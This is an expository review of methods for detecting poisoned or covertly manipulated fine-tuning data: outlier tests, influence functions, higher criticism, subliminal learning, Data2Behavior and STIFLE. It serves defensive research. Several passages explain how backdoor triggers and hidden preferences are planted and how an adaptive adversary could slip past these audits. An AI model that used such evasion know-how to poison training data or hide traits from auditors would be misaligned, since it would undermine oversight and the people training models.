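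An isolation forest needs neither labels nor a trained model. It picks a numeric column at random, splits the rows at a random value in that column, and repeats this on each group until every row is alone. A row far from the others is usually alone after a few splits. A row's score is the average number of splits needed to isolate it over many random runs.

Clustering and spectral signatures can also run on ordinary embeddings, but they then lose their main advantage, which comes from training a model on the suspect data. Training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, and a trigger predicts it very well. When Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to images instead of activations, the signal was too weak to detect. There is no reason to expect an embedding model to amplify the trigger either, because it was not trained on examples that pair the trigger with a label. *Optimizing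 Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, therefore also starts by training a model on the suspect data.

### How separate the planted rows must be

Spectral signatures computed from a trained model's activations worked very well on small images. Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures in a class of 5,000. In four of the eight main experiments with 250 planted pictures, the method found them all. In the other four, it missed between 7 and 57. Even with 57 left, retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

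The method also found every mislabelled car in a more varied class, "pets", which Tran and colleagues made by merging cats and dogs. Detection has been harder in text. In He and colleagues' experiments, both clustering and a method related to spectral signatures missed many planted rows.

A small share of planted rows is a more basic problem. Suppose honest rows have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the planted rows, a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, have the same spread around an average that lies $\Delta$ away. Along the line between the two averages, the variance is

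$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

With 5% planted and a gap of 11 standard deviations, the variance along the line is 6.7, so the line stands out as the main direction. With 25 planted rows among 52,000, the size of the public instruction dataset Alpaca, even a gap of 10 standard deviations raises the variance only from 1 to 1.05. The main direction will almost certainly be something else, such as subject, language or length. The planted rows would be obvious along the right line, but the tester doesn't know which line that is.

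Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the gap is at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, which is about 11 when 5% of rows are planted and about 112 when 25 rows in 52,000 are. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the smallest constant, but the gap it requires grows quickly as planted rows become rarer.

The tester must also supply an upper limit on the number of planted rows, and the method removes 1.5 times that many. With a limit of 250 per label, it deletes 375 rows from every class, including classes with no planted rows. It ranks rows by how suspicious they look but does not determine whether anyone manipulated the dataset.

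### The influence of one training row

Outlier scores can flag rows that have no effect on the model and miss harmful rows that look ordinary. Influence functions instead estimate how each row affects the model's output. Suppose a fine-tuned model classifies a hostile comment as friendly, and the tester wants to know which rows are responsible. Removing each row in turn and fine-tuning again would show this, but a dataset of 50,000 rows would need 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from one trained model.

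Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a training row $z$, meaning how badly it predicts that row's response, and let $q$ be a test example. With $N$ training rows, removing $z$ would raise the loss on $q$ by approximately

$$I(z,q)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to each model parameter. $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the row were removed. A positive influence means the row improved the model's prediction on $q$, and a negative influence means it worsened it. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one tends to improve predictions on the other.

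For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, $H$ has about $1.7\times10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to calculate exactly in practice. An approximation that Anthropic applied to language models makes the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training ended at a well-behaved minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks, so the scores are rough estimates.

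### Rows whose influence does not reverse

Good training examples can have a large influence too, so *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) tests how influence changes when the meaning of the test examples is reversed. The method averages each training row's influence over a set of test examples, reverses their meaning, for instance by putting "Not:" in front of them, and calculates the influence again. A clean row about sentiment should help with one version and hinder the other, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned row has taught the model to respond to a trigger, which is still present after the reversal, so its influence should remain strong and keep its sign.

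The first experiment used T5-small, a very small Google model. Li fine-tuned it on 50,000 rows from ten tasks, including 1,000 planted rows in which a trigger phrase always appeared with a positive label. The attack was not very effective, raising the share of positive answers over 32 test tasks from 62% to 64%, although the increase was 10 to 12 percentage points on five of them. On 15 tasks, the model labeled either every example positive or none, whether or not its training data included the planted rows.

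The method flagged 653 rows when it used a single way of reversing the meaning, and 23 of them (3.5%) were planted. Picking rows at random would give 2%. Li had also chosen the 100 test examples with the most trigger words, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

Li then used six transformations, which negated, paraphrased or rearranged the text. One rule flags the rows whose influence varies most between transformations. The other, a vote, flags rows that rank high under several kinds of transformation. Li tested both on 1,000 film reviews, of which 33 were planted. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

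| Rule | Planted rows found | Honest rows flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 33 of 33 | 17 | 66% |
| Voting | 30 of 33 | 0 | 100% |
| Both combined | 33 of 33 | 67 | 33% |

These results are much better, but the figures for voting are hard to reconcile with the others. Three missed rows in 1,000 would mean an accuracy of 99.7%, but Li reports 95.0%. If one rule flagged 17 honest rows and the other none, combining their flags can't produce 67. The variance rule's figures are consistent, but its reasoning is nearly the opposite of the original idea, because it looks for influence that changes a lot rather than influence that stays the same. According to Li, each transformation interacts differently with the trigger, while honest rows reverse consistently.

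The rules did not depend heavily on the particular transformations. When Li set the thresholds with two kinds of transformation and tested them on the third, the method found 92% to 98% of planted rows, and 71% to 83% of the rows it flagged were planted.

A thousand rows are too few to show how well the method would work on a full dataset. In a dataset of 52,000 rows with 25 planted, the variance rule's false positive rate of 1.8% would produce about 910 false flags. Even a rule with no false flags among 967 clean rows could have a true false positive rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 160 false flags in the same dataset.

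### What removal restored

Li removed the 50 film reviews the variance rule had flagged and fine-tuned again. The share of positive answers on the tasks the attack had affected returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data.

The second task was GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B as the model. Li altered 1% of the training rows so that questions containing a trigger name had one fixed, irrelevant sentence as the answer. The ten most suspicious rows included 6 altered ones, and the top 100 included 15, compared with 1 expected by chance. After Li removed those 100 rows and retrained, the model never produced the sentence, and its accuracy on normal problems did not change.

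This recovery is surprising, because about 60 of the roughly 75 planted rows were still in the data. The method may have found the most effective planted rows, or the remaining ones may have been too few to teach the behaviour. Removing 100 rows at random and retraining would help separate these explanations from ordinary variation between training runs. The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the deletion did no harm, since the model could solve only a small percentage of the problems.

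Simpler tests could have found both sets of planted rows. In the first experiment, the trigger phrase appeared 1,000 times with the same label, which gives a word z-score of about 32 if the labels are balanced. In the second, anyone who recomputed the answers or searched for repeated responses would have found every planted row. So the experiments don't show that influence scores catch anything a simpler check would miss. Influence scores did do better than one simple check, removing the rows the model predicts worst, since none of the 1,000 rows with the highest loss was planted.

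Li also tried a third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, but did not have enough memory to run the six transformations. A simple threshold caught every planted row, but only 5.9% of the rows it flagged were planted. Since 5% of the data was planted, the threshold must have flagged about 85% of the dataset.

### Between two rounds of fine-tuning

Influence scores are computed from the gradients of a model that has already trained on the suspect data, so a buyer cannot use them before any fine-tuning. Removing the flagged rows does not repair that model, so the buyer has to train again. The buyer can therefore fine-tune a small model in isolation first, score the rows, clean the dataset, and then train the large model that people will use. This assumes that rows that influence the small model also influence the large one.

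The calculation is also slow. Li needed up to four hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, to score 1,000 rows with T5-small. At that rate, 52,000 rows would take almost nine days, and larger models need more computation per row. A buyer could save time by scoring only the rows that a faster test has flagged.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures in their original form also run after training, though they need only one pass through the data. An isolation forest can run before any fine-tuning, as can either of these two methods if it uses general-purpose embeddings.

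### Detecting a group without finding its members

All of these methods give each row a score. A tester can use the scores to check whether the dataset has too many high values overall, or to identify the planted rows. It can be clear that there are too many high scores even when it is unclear which rows are planted.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for the first question from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test whether the number of significant results is itself significant. Higher criticism does this at every level $\alpha$ up to some limit, usually one half, and takes the largest result:

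$$HC=\max_{\alpha}\;\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(F(\alpha)-\alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $F(\alpha)$ is the share with a p-value of at most $\alpha$. The tester doesn't have to know how many rows are planted or how unusual they are.

Suppose a dataset has 52,000 rows. Honest rows have scores from a standard normal distribution, and the scores of 25 planted rows are higher by $\mu$ standard deviations. The theory expresses the planted share as a power of the dataset's size, $25/52{,}000=n^{-\beta}$, which gives $\beta=0.704$. For $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.75, Donoho and Jin show that detection becomes possible in large datasets when $\mu$ exceeds

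$$\sqrt{2\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right)\ln n}=\sqrt{2\times0.204\times10.86}\approx2.1.$$

Below this boundary, no test can reliably tell the manipulated dataset from an honest one. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give the corresponding boundary for picking out most of the planted rows:

$$\sqrt{2\beta\ln n}=\sqrt{2\times0.704\times10.86}\approx3.9.$$

Picking out all of them without mistakes takes a shift of about 7.2.

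These boundaries are limits for very large datasets, and 52,000 rows are not enough to reach the first one. The table counts the rows with scores above 3.9:

| Shift of planted rows | Planted rows above 3.9 | Honest rows above 3.9 | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.9 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 5.0 | 21.6 | 2.5 | 13.7 |

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations in which a threshold of about 3.3 gives a false positive rate of 5%, for a version of the test that ignores p-values below $1/n$ because they make the original unstable. At a shift of 2.1, the planted rows add only 0.6 to the test's value, so the test would almost always miss them. At a shift of 3.0, the best cut-off gives an expected value of about 3.3, so the chance of detection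 is roughly even. Even after a detection, deleting every row above 3.9 would leave about 20 of the 25 planted rows. At a shift of 3.9, the same deletion would remove half of them.

Higher criticism does better with larger numbers. In a simulation with a million scores, 1,000 of them raised by 2 standard deviations, it clearly separated manipulated sets from honest ones. With only 25 planted rows among 52,000, it has little advantage over checking whether the single highest score is too high, a test that in theory can detect planted rows only if their scores are raised by more than 2.12 standard deviations.

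The test depends heavily on the null model because it uses the most extreme scores. If honest scores followed a distribution with a slightly heavier tail (a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1), about 37 honest rows would score above 3.9, compared with 2.5 under a normal distribution, and the test would flag an honest dataset. In Donoho and Jin's own genetics example, which used data from leukaemia patients, the p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal scores but about 0.01 when they estimated it by shuffling the data. Influence scores are far from normal, with a sharp peak at zero, so a buyer would need scores from honest datasets to set the threshold.

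Detecting a group is enough for a buyer who is willing to decline the dataset, but cleaning it requires identifying the members.

### When every row has moved

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a covert preference survived eleven defences applied to the data alone, four of which were outlier tests on general-purpose embeddings.

Outlier tests assume that most rows are clean and that the planted minority lies apart from them. A manipulation spread evenly over the dataset satisfies neither assumption. Imagine, as a simplification, that it moves every row's embedding $x_i$ by the same amount $\delta$. The average moves by $\delta$ too, so each row's distance from the average is

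$$(x_i+\delta)-(\bar x+\delta)=x_i-\bar x,$$

exactly as before. The clusters, the main direction of variation and the number of cuts needed to isolate a row all stay the same. The earlier formula for the variance gives the same answer, since the added term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ vanishes when the planted share $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, just as it does when the share is close to 0.

Training on the data first does not help if every row contributes a little to the preference, because no row then has an unusual influence. Removing the 1% of rows with the highest scores leaves the other 99% in place. Higher criticism also fails if the tester calculates the p-values from the suspect dataset itself, because the shifted rows then form the baseline.

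An adaptive adversary can therefore pass in two ways. The first is to keep a minority of planted rows close to the honest ones. This limits how distinctive each row can be, so the adversary may need more of them, and a group test can still detect their combined effect. Tran and colleagues argue that a trained network tends to amplify whatever makes a backdoor work, which makes the planted rows harder to hide in activations than in embeddings. The second way is to change nearly the whole dataset, which a seller can do but a single contributor can't.

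Comparing the dataset with outside data can still reveal a uniform shift. If the average of 52,000 embeddings moves by 0.02 standard deviations along some direction, it ends up 4.6 standard errors from a known honest average. But two honest datasets can easily differ by more than that, so the buyer needs either closely matched reference data or a way to tell which directions of change reflect a preference and which reflect a harmless difference in style.

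## Predicting hidden preferences from a model's activations

A buyer might be able to use the model they plan to train to find which differences between a suspect dataset and honest data matter. Researchers have run suspect data through models before fine-tuning and tried to predict from the activations what the models would learn. Most of their test cases come from subliminal learning, in which a model learns a preference from text that never mentions it.

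### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and published in *Nature* in 2026, that a "student" model can pick up a "teacher" model's preference by training on data the teacher wrote about something unrelated. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the results. Students trained on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and mathematical reasoning could also carry a preference, and number sequences from a teacher that behaved harmfully made students behave harmfully too. The preferences were mostly simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call for research on more complex traits.

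A word filter can't detect a preference hidden in a list of numbers, and counting how often each number occurs wouldn't help either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within the responses destroys the effect. Shuffling leaves every frequency unchanged, so the frequencies alone can't carry the preference.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary prose can also transmit a preference. Their teacher models paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins then chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no such preference. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for three other animals. When every sentence instead disparaged dolphins, the effect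 for dolphins was still 18.1 points.

The researchers also looked for telltale words. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, out of 10,000 rows each. If the word were equally common in both, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time.

### Why the two models must match

Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why. By this theorem, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

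The idea is simple when the student copies the teacher's numerical outputs. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let $J$ describe how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces this gap changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

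$$\delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its sensitivities then differ from the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the condition on small image models. A student saw only random noise and copied teacher outputs that had played no part in the teacher's training. It still learned to classify handwritten digits much better than chance, but only if it had started with the teacher's weights.

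The link between a preference and a number sequence may come from chance features of a model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. This should have weakened a link based on meaning, but the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, two openly available models. A buyer therefore has to look for the preference using the model they intend to train, because another model may not have the same link.

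*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), by Andrew Draganov and three colleagues, describes an apparent exception, in which normal-looking text transmitted a liking for Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City to models from other families. Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still had associations with its subject after filtering. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* would rather call the effect "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. The distinction matters to a tester because other methods could find associations in the text.

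### Data2Behavior

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a dataset's unintended effects before training, a task they call Data2Behavior. They run every row through the original model and record the activations at the row's last token (a word or part of a word). If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of activations for row $i$ in layer $l$ of the model, the average over $n$ rows is

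$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}.$$

They then ask the original model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it computes an answer, they add the average to its own activations $a^{(l)}$ in every layer:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The prediction is the share of responses that mention the target, such as pandas. The push changes no parameters, but the researchers expect it to imitate the effect of training on the data.

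They tested this on number sequences from a panda-loving teacher and on Draganov and colleagues' datasets about Reagan, the UK and New York. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were:

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

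Wang and colleagues call the method reliable. It did better than a keyword search and a language model that read the data for hidden signals, neither of which found anything, and its predictions for pandas and the UK were close. But it predicted almost the same rise for Reagan (12.6 points) as for pandas (12.4), when the real rises were 89.0 and 16.6 points. It also predicted a rise for New York, but the rate fell sharply. The average error over the four targets was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change.

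Mentions of New York also fell to 0.8% after training on comparable data without the manipulation, so the manipulation probably did not cause the collapse. Wang and colleagues do not explain it. They counted mentions in Qwen's written reasoning as well as in its answers, so training on short answers may have reduced mentions by shortening the reasoning. Mentions were slightly more common after training on the manipulated data than on the unmanipulated data, which is the direction the method predicted. This would somewhat reassure a buyer who only wants to detect manipulation, but not one who wants to know how the finished model will behave.

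The method also underestimated the change in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it predicted 23.2% for pandas and training produced 63.4%.

### Choosing the strength of the push

Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the strongest result for which the model still wrote coherent text. Because $\alpha=0$ leaves the model unchanged, the reported result can't be lower than the original rate, and the method could not have predicted the fall in New York's rate.

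The choice of $\alpha$ makes a large difference. These are the predictions for Reagan, using averages over different numbers of rows:

| Rows averaged | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 4.4% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 10.0% |

At 3, the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense. Below that, adding the average makes the model mention Reagan more and subtracting it makes the model mention him less, as we would expect from a real signal.

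The method's predictions about safety do not always pass this check. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 hostile prompts. The original rate was 40.75%. The method predicted that training on 100 harmless instructions that discussed safety would raise it to 47.25%. After training, the rate was 41.85%, a rise within chance variation. Subtracting the average at the same strength also raised the rate, to 48.0%, so the predicted rise may have come from disturbing the model rather than from anything in the data. The result was more convincing for a second set of 100 instructions, which did not discuss safety. Adding its average raised the rate to 52.1%, while subtracting it left the rate at 40.35%. The rate after training was 44.85%.

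A buyer also needs to know how often honest data would produce a warning. The paper's 0% predictions for all four targets on unmanipulated data don't measure this, because Wang and colleagues replaced a prediction with zero whenever it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied with the model and the task. To estimate a false positive rate, they would have to fix both the threshold and the choice of $\alpha$ in advance and then test many new honest datasets.

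### Mixed data and unknown preferences

All 8,747 rows of the dataset came from the manipulated source, so four rows predicted Reagan's rise about as well as 256 did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that prediction would be harder if the dataset also contained normal rows.

If a share $w$ of the rows is manipulated and each of those rows moves by $\delta$, the average moves by $w\delta$. If 100 rows out of 10,000 each move by half a standard deviation, the average moves by 0.005 standard deviations, which is half its chance variation of 0.01. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it also magnifies the part of the average that comes from unmanipulated rows, and the model breaks down. A buyer with reference data could first subtract the average for unmanipulated data and add only the difference, but the chance variation would remain.

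The researchers also knew what to ask. Someone who suspects nothing in particular would have to ask about hundreds of politicians, brands and countries, correct for the number of questions, and hope that the list includes the right one. (Egan and colleagues, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover a preference that nobody has named.)

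### The time saved

On one A100 chip, the method took 449 seconds for the panda data with Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. For the New York data, it took 459 seconds, compared with 1,708. With a Gemma model, it took 708 seconds for the panda data, compared with 7,371. In these cases, the method took 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning.

That is useful for screening many datasets. For a single dataset, the buyer saves 35 minutes on Qwen but gets a rough prediction instead of a trained model he can question directly. The saving would matter more with a very large dataset, especially if a sample of the rows is enough.

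### The same data can have different effects

The outcome of fine-tuning also depends on how the buyer trains, which limits any prediction made from the data and the original model alone. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A setting called the rank determines their number. After training on number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves, student models named wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, up from 8.9%. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect of such sequences disappeared.

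The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, mattered even more. Students trained at rank 8 with a prompt calling them ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with a prompt calling them Qwen.

Hu and colleagues recovered preferences from datasets whose students had not acquired them, so a prediction is safer to read as a warning about what the data could teach than as a forecast of what a student will learn. A buyer might still want to reject such a dataset, because a student trained with different settings could acquire the preference.

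### An audit with a control group

Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea more strictly by including control data from the same source. They asked the original model to talk about each of 55 animals, then subtracted its average activations over all the animals from its activations for each one. This gave them a direction for each animal. They then compared the average activations on 512 rows from a teacher with a preference and 512 control rows from the same model without one.

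The difference showed no relationship to the preferred animal, and adding it to the model's activations did not produce a coherent preference. These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' success on the panda data, which also consisted of number sequences. The studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues did not subtract a control average, so part of their predicted rise could come from number sequences in general.

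The audit had more success with gradients, here meaning how the model's activations would have to change for it to predict the text better. Activations reflect how a model reads a text, and a list of numbers may read much the same whoever wrote it. Gradients compare the numbers in the text with the ones the model itself would have chosen. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, give a derivation that makes this precise. If $p_0$ is the original model's list of probabilities for the next token, $p_T$ is the teacher's, and $J$ now describes how sensitive the model's output is to its activations, the average direction of improvement is

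$$J^{\top}(p_T-p_0).$$

If the original model wrote the text itself, the two lists are equal and the average is zero. This null model is unusually exact and in principle needs no reference data. But sellers filter their data, which also moves the average away from zero, so we still need a control group with the same filtering.

The average gradient for each animal's dataset aligned clearly with that animal's direction in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. In both cases, the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding the animal's direction to its activations. When they used a written instruction instead, the gradients did not reveal the preference in either model, even though the Llama students then named the target animal in nearly all of their answers.

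Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, did find a weak signal in data from an instructed teacher. They subtracted the gradient for clean data and compared the result with the exact change that the teacher's instruction made to the activations. Hadley and Gultepe used a general direction for the animal, which may be a poorer match. But a direction they tried to learn from the instructed teachers' data did not reliably produce the preference, so the choice of direction can't be the whole explanation. A buyer can't calculate Blank and colleagues' direction without the instruction.

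More data would not make the gradient point straight at the preference. Chen and colleagues show that it points towards $F\Delta$ instead of the preference direction $\Delta$, where $F$ measures how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions on this kind of text. Suppose a preference has equal parts along 100 directions, and one of them affects number sequences 100 times as strongly as the others. The cosine similarity between $F\Delta$ and $\Delta$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is then only

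$$\frac{100+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2+99}}\approx 0.20.$$

A larger dataset makes the estimate more precise, but the estimated direction is still wrong. Partly reversing the distortion helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but they used the known preference to decide how far to reverse it.

Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge the same problem, saying that they would probably not have identified the hidden signals without having the correct directions in advance.

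### Candidate directions and reference data

The audit has the same design as Pitt and Hill's comparison of one worker's notebooks with his colleagues', except that the features come from the model. In both cases, the result depends on how closely the reference data match the data being tested, and few buyers will have control rows generated by the same model from the same kind of prompts.

Testing specific directions makes a close match less important, because the buyer can ignore changes unrelated to any preference on the list. Lengthening the list raises the detection threshold only slightly. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.022. A Bonferroni correction at the 1% level then gives a threshold of about 0.08 for 55 candidates and 0.12 for 50,000. However, real activations are not spread randomly over all directions,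 so the buyer should set the threshold from several honest datasets.

Blank and colleagues' results suggest a way to shorten the list. The researchers added the direction for each of 16 animals to the original model and measured how strongly its preferences changed. Students tended to learn to like the animals with larger effects, and they did not learn to like any of the four animals whose direction had no effect.

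### What an adversary would have to keep unchanged

To evade detection, an adaptive adversary who knows the probed model and the questions must build a dataset whose average activation affects the answers as an honest dataset's would. The rows must also teach the hidden preference, so the adversary has fewer to choose from and may end up teaching it less strongly. A trace could remain in how the activations vary around their average, at tokens other than the last, or in answers to questions the buyer has kept private.

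An adversary may be able to meet this condition without any effort. The number sequences in the audit transmitted preferences and left no visible trace in the average activations, although nobody had tried to hide one.

Passing a gradient test should be harder, because training follows the gradients. If the average gradient has no component along a preference, a first step of plain gradient descent will not move the model towards it. The adversary would then depend on later steps or on directions that the buyer does not test. But most training uses optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter, so the plain average is an imperfect guide to what a model will learn. Blank and colleagues found that language models acquired preferences subliminally only with such optimisers. The data from instructed teachers also passed Hadley and Gultepe's gradient test without being adapted to do so.

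The need for a shared base model limits the adversary more than either test does. Data that work only on one base model are harmless to a buyer who trains a different one, so the adversary has to know or guess which model the buyer will train. A buyer who knows which model wrote the data can train one from a different family, though this would not have protected against the datasets about Reagan, the UK and New York.

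## Recovering an unknown trait by trial fine-tuning and prompt search

A buyer can also learn what a dataset teaches by fine-tuning a trial model on it, testing that model in isolation, and then discarding it. The trial can use a small model or train only a small adapter, as LoRA does. Although this is still fine-tuning, it can serve as an early check because it happens before anyone trains the model that people will use. It can also be quick, taking less than an hour for Qwen3-14B on the panda data.

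As with Data2Behavior, it is hard to know what to ask the model. Two recent methods try to recover a trait that nobody has named. One compares several trial fine-tuning runs, and the other searches for a prompt that has the same effect as fine-tuning on the data.

### What several trial runs have in common

STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same source. The buyer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how every parameter changed. If the source passes a trait into everything it writes, as in subliminal learning, each update should contain a similar small push towards the trait. The changes that teach skills should vary more between updates, because tasks such as writing code and summarising news use different skills.

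Let $\Delta_j$ be the list of parameter changes from dataset $j$, and let $v$ be a direction in parameter space. The coefficient $c_j(v)=\Delta_j\cdot v$ measures how far dataset $j$ moved the model in that direction. If the coefficients have mean $\bar c(v)$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ across the datasets, the direction's inconsistency is

$$\rho(v)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar c(v)^2}.$$

Simply averaging the updates would not isolate the trait, because skills usually account for most of the change. STIFLE gives less weight to directions that vary a lot. Its estimate of the trait is

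$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean update and $S$ is the scatter matrix, which records how the updates vary around that mean. If two directions vary independently, each gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance:

| Direction | Mean | Variance | Inconsistency | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

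The trait is one tenth as large as the capability in the plain average but 250 times as large in the estimate.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions. The trait must push every update the same way and be much more consistent than any skill the datasets share. Its strength must be unrelated to how heavily each dataset uses those skills. Finally, whatever is peculiar to one dataset must roughly cancel out in the average. If the trait's inconsistency is at most $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ and that of every shared skill is at least $\rho_{\text{skill}}$, the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

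$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2,$$

plus a small error because the other assumptions hold only approximately. In the example, the bound is $(0.01/0.25)^2$, or 0.16%.

Consistency is weaker evidence in practice than this suggests. Egan and colleagues calculated each estimate from nine updates of about 20 million numbers each. With so many numbers, all nine updates almost always have exactly the same coefficient in some direction, whether or not the source has a trait. They acknowledge that the method always returns a direction, and that somebody then has to find out what that direction does.

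### Ten tasks and nine animals

To test the method, researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love one of nine animals and had it write data for ten tasks. Earlier research on subliminal learning had used three of these: number sequences, code and mathematical reasoning. The seven new tasks were answering common-sense questions, summarising news articles, and continuing lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. A language model filtered out hints of the animal, such as the names Lionel and Leo, which Qwen often wrote when told to love lions.

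In the main results, all eight tasks (the seven new ones and mathematical reasoning) passed preferences to students, but unevenly. Lists of names worked well for every animal. News summaries made students choose whales nearly 100% of the time but had no effect on their preference for giraffes. Students trained on either kind of reasoning data showed little preference until the test questions also asked them to reason before answering. A trial model can therefore look normal just because the buyer's questions don't resemble the training prompts.

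For each animal, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the model trained on the tenth. Subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference without harming performance on the task, though they did not measure performance for code. The direction therefore carried over to a task they had not used to estimate it.

A buyer who doesn't know the trait can exaggerate the edit until the trait becomes obvious. In the paper's test, subtracting about five to eight times the original component made the model mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. Subtracting more made it write nonsense. Subtracting too much should push the model away from the trait, and the paper doesn't explain why it brought the animal back instead. The paper also reports no such test on data from a neutral teacher, so it is unclear how often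 the method would suggest a trait that isn't there.

### When the shared direction is the wrong one

Few buyers will have ten datasets on different tasks from one source. Splitting one dataset into ten parts won't help much if all the parts teach the same skill, because the skill will be as consistent across them as the trait. A seller's harmless writing style could also be more consistent than either the skill or the trait.

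If a seller manipulates only one dataset in ten, and the trait's coefficient is 1 in that dataset and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.09. The trait's inconsistency is then 9, far above the capability's 0.25, so STIFLE would suppress it. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers erratically poses little danger because the student won't reliably inherit it, but a buyer's model trained on the manipulated dataset could still acquire the trait. Comparing the sources to find the outlier would suit this case better.

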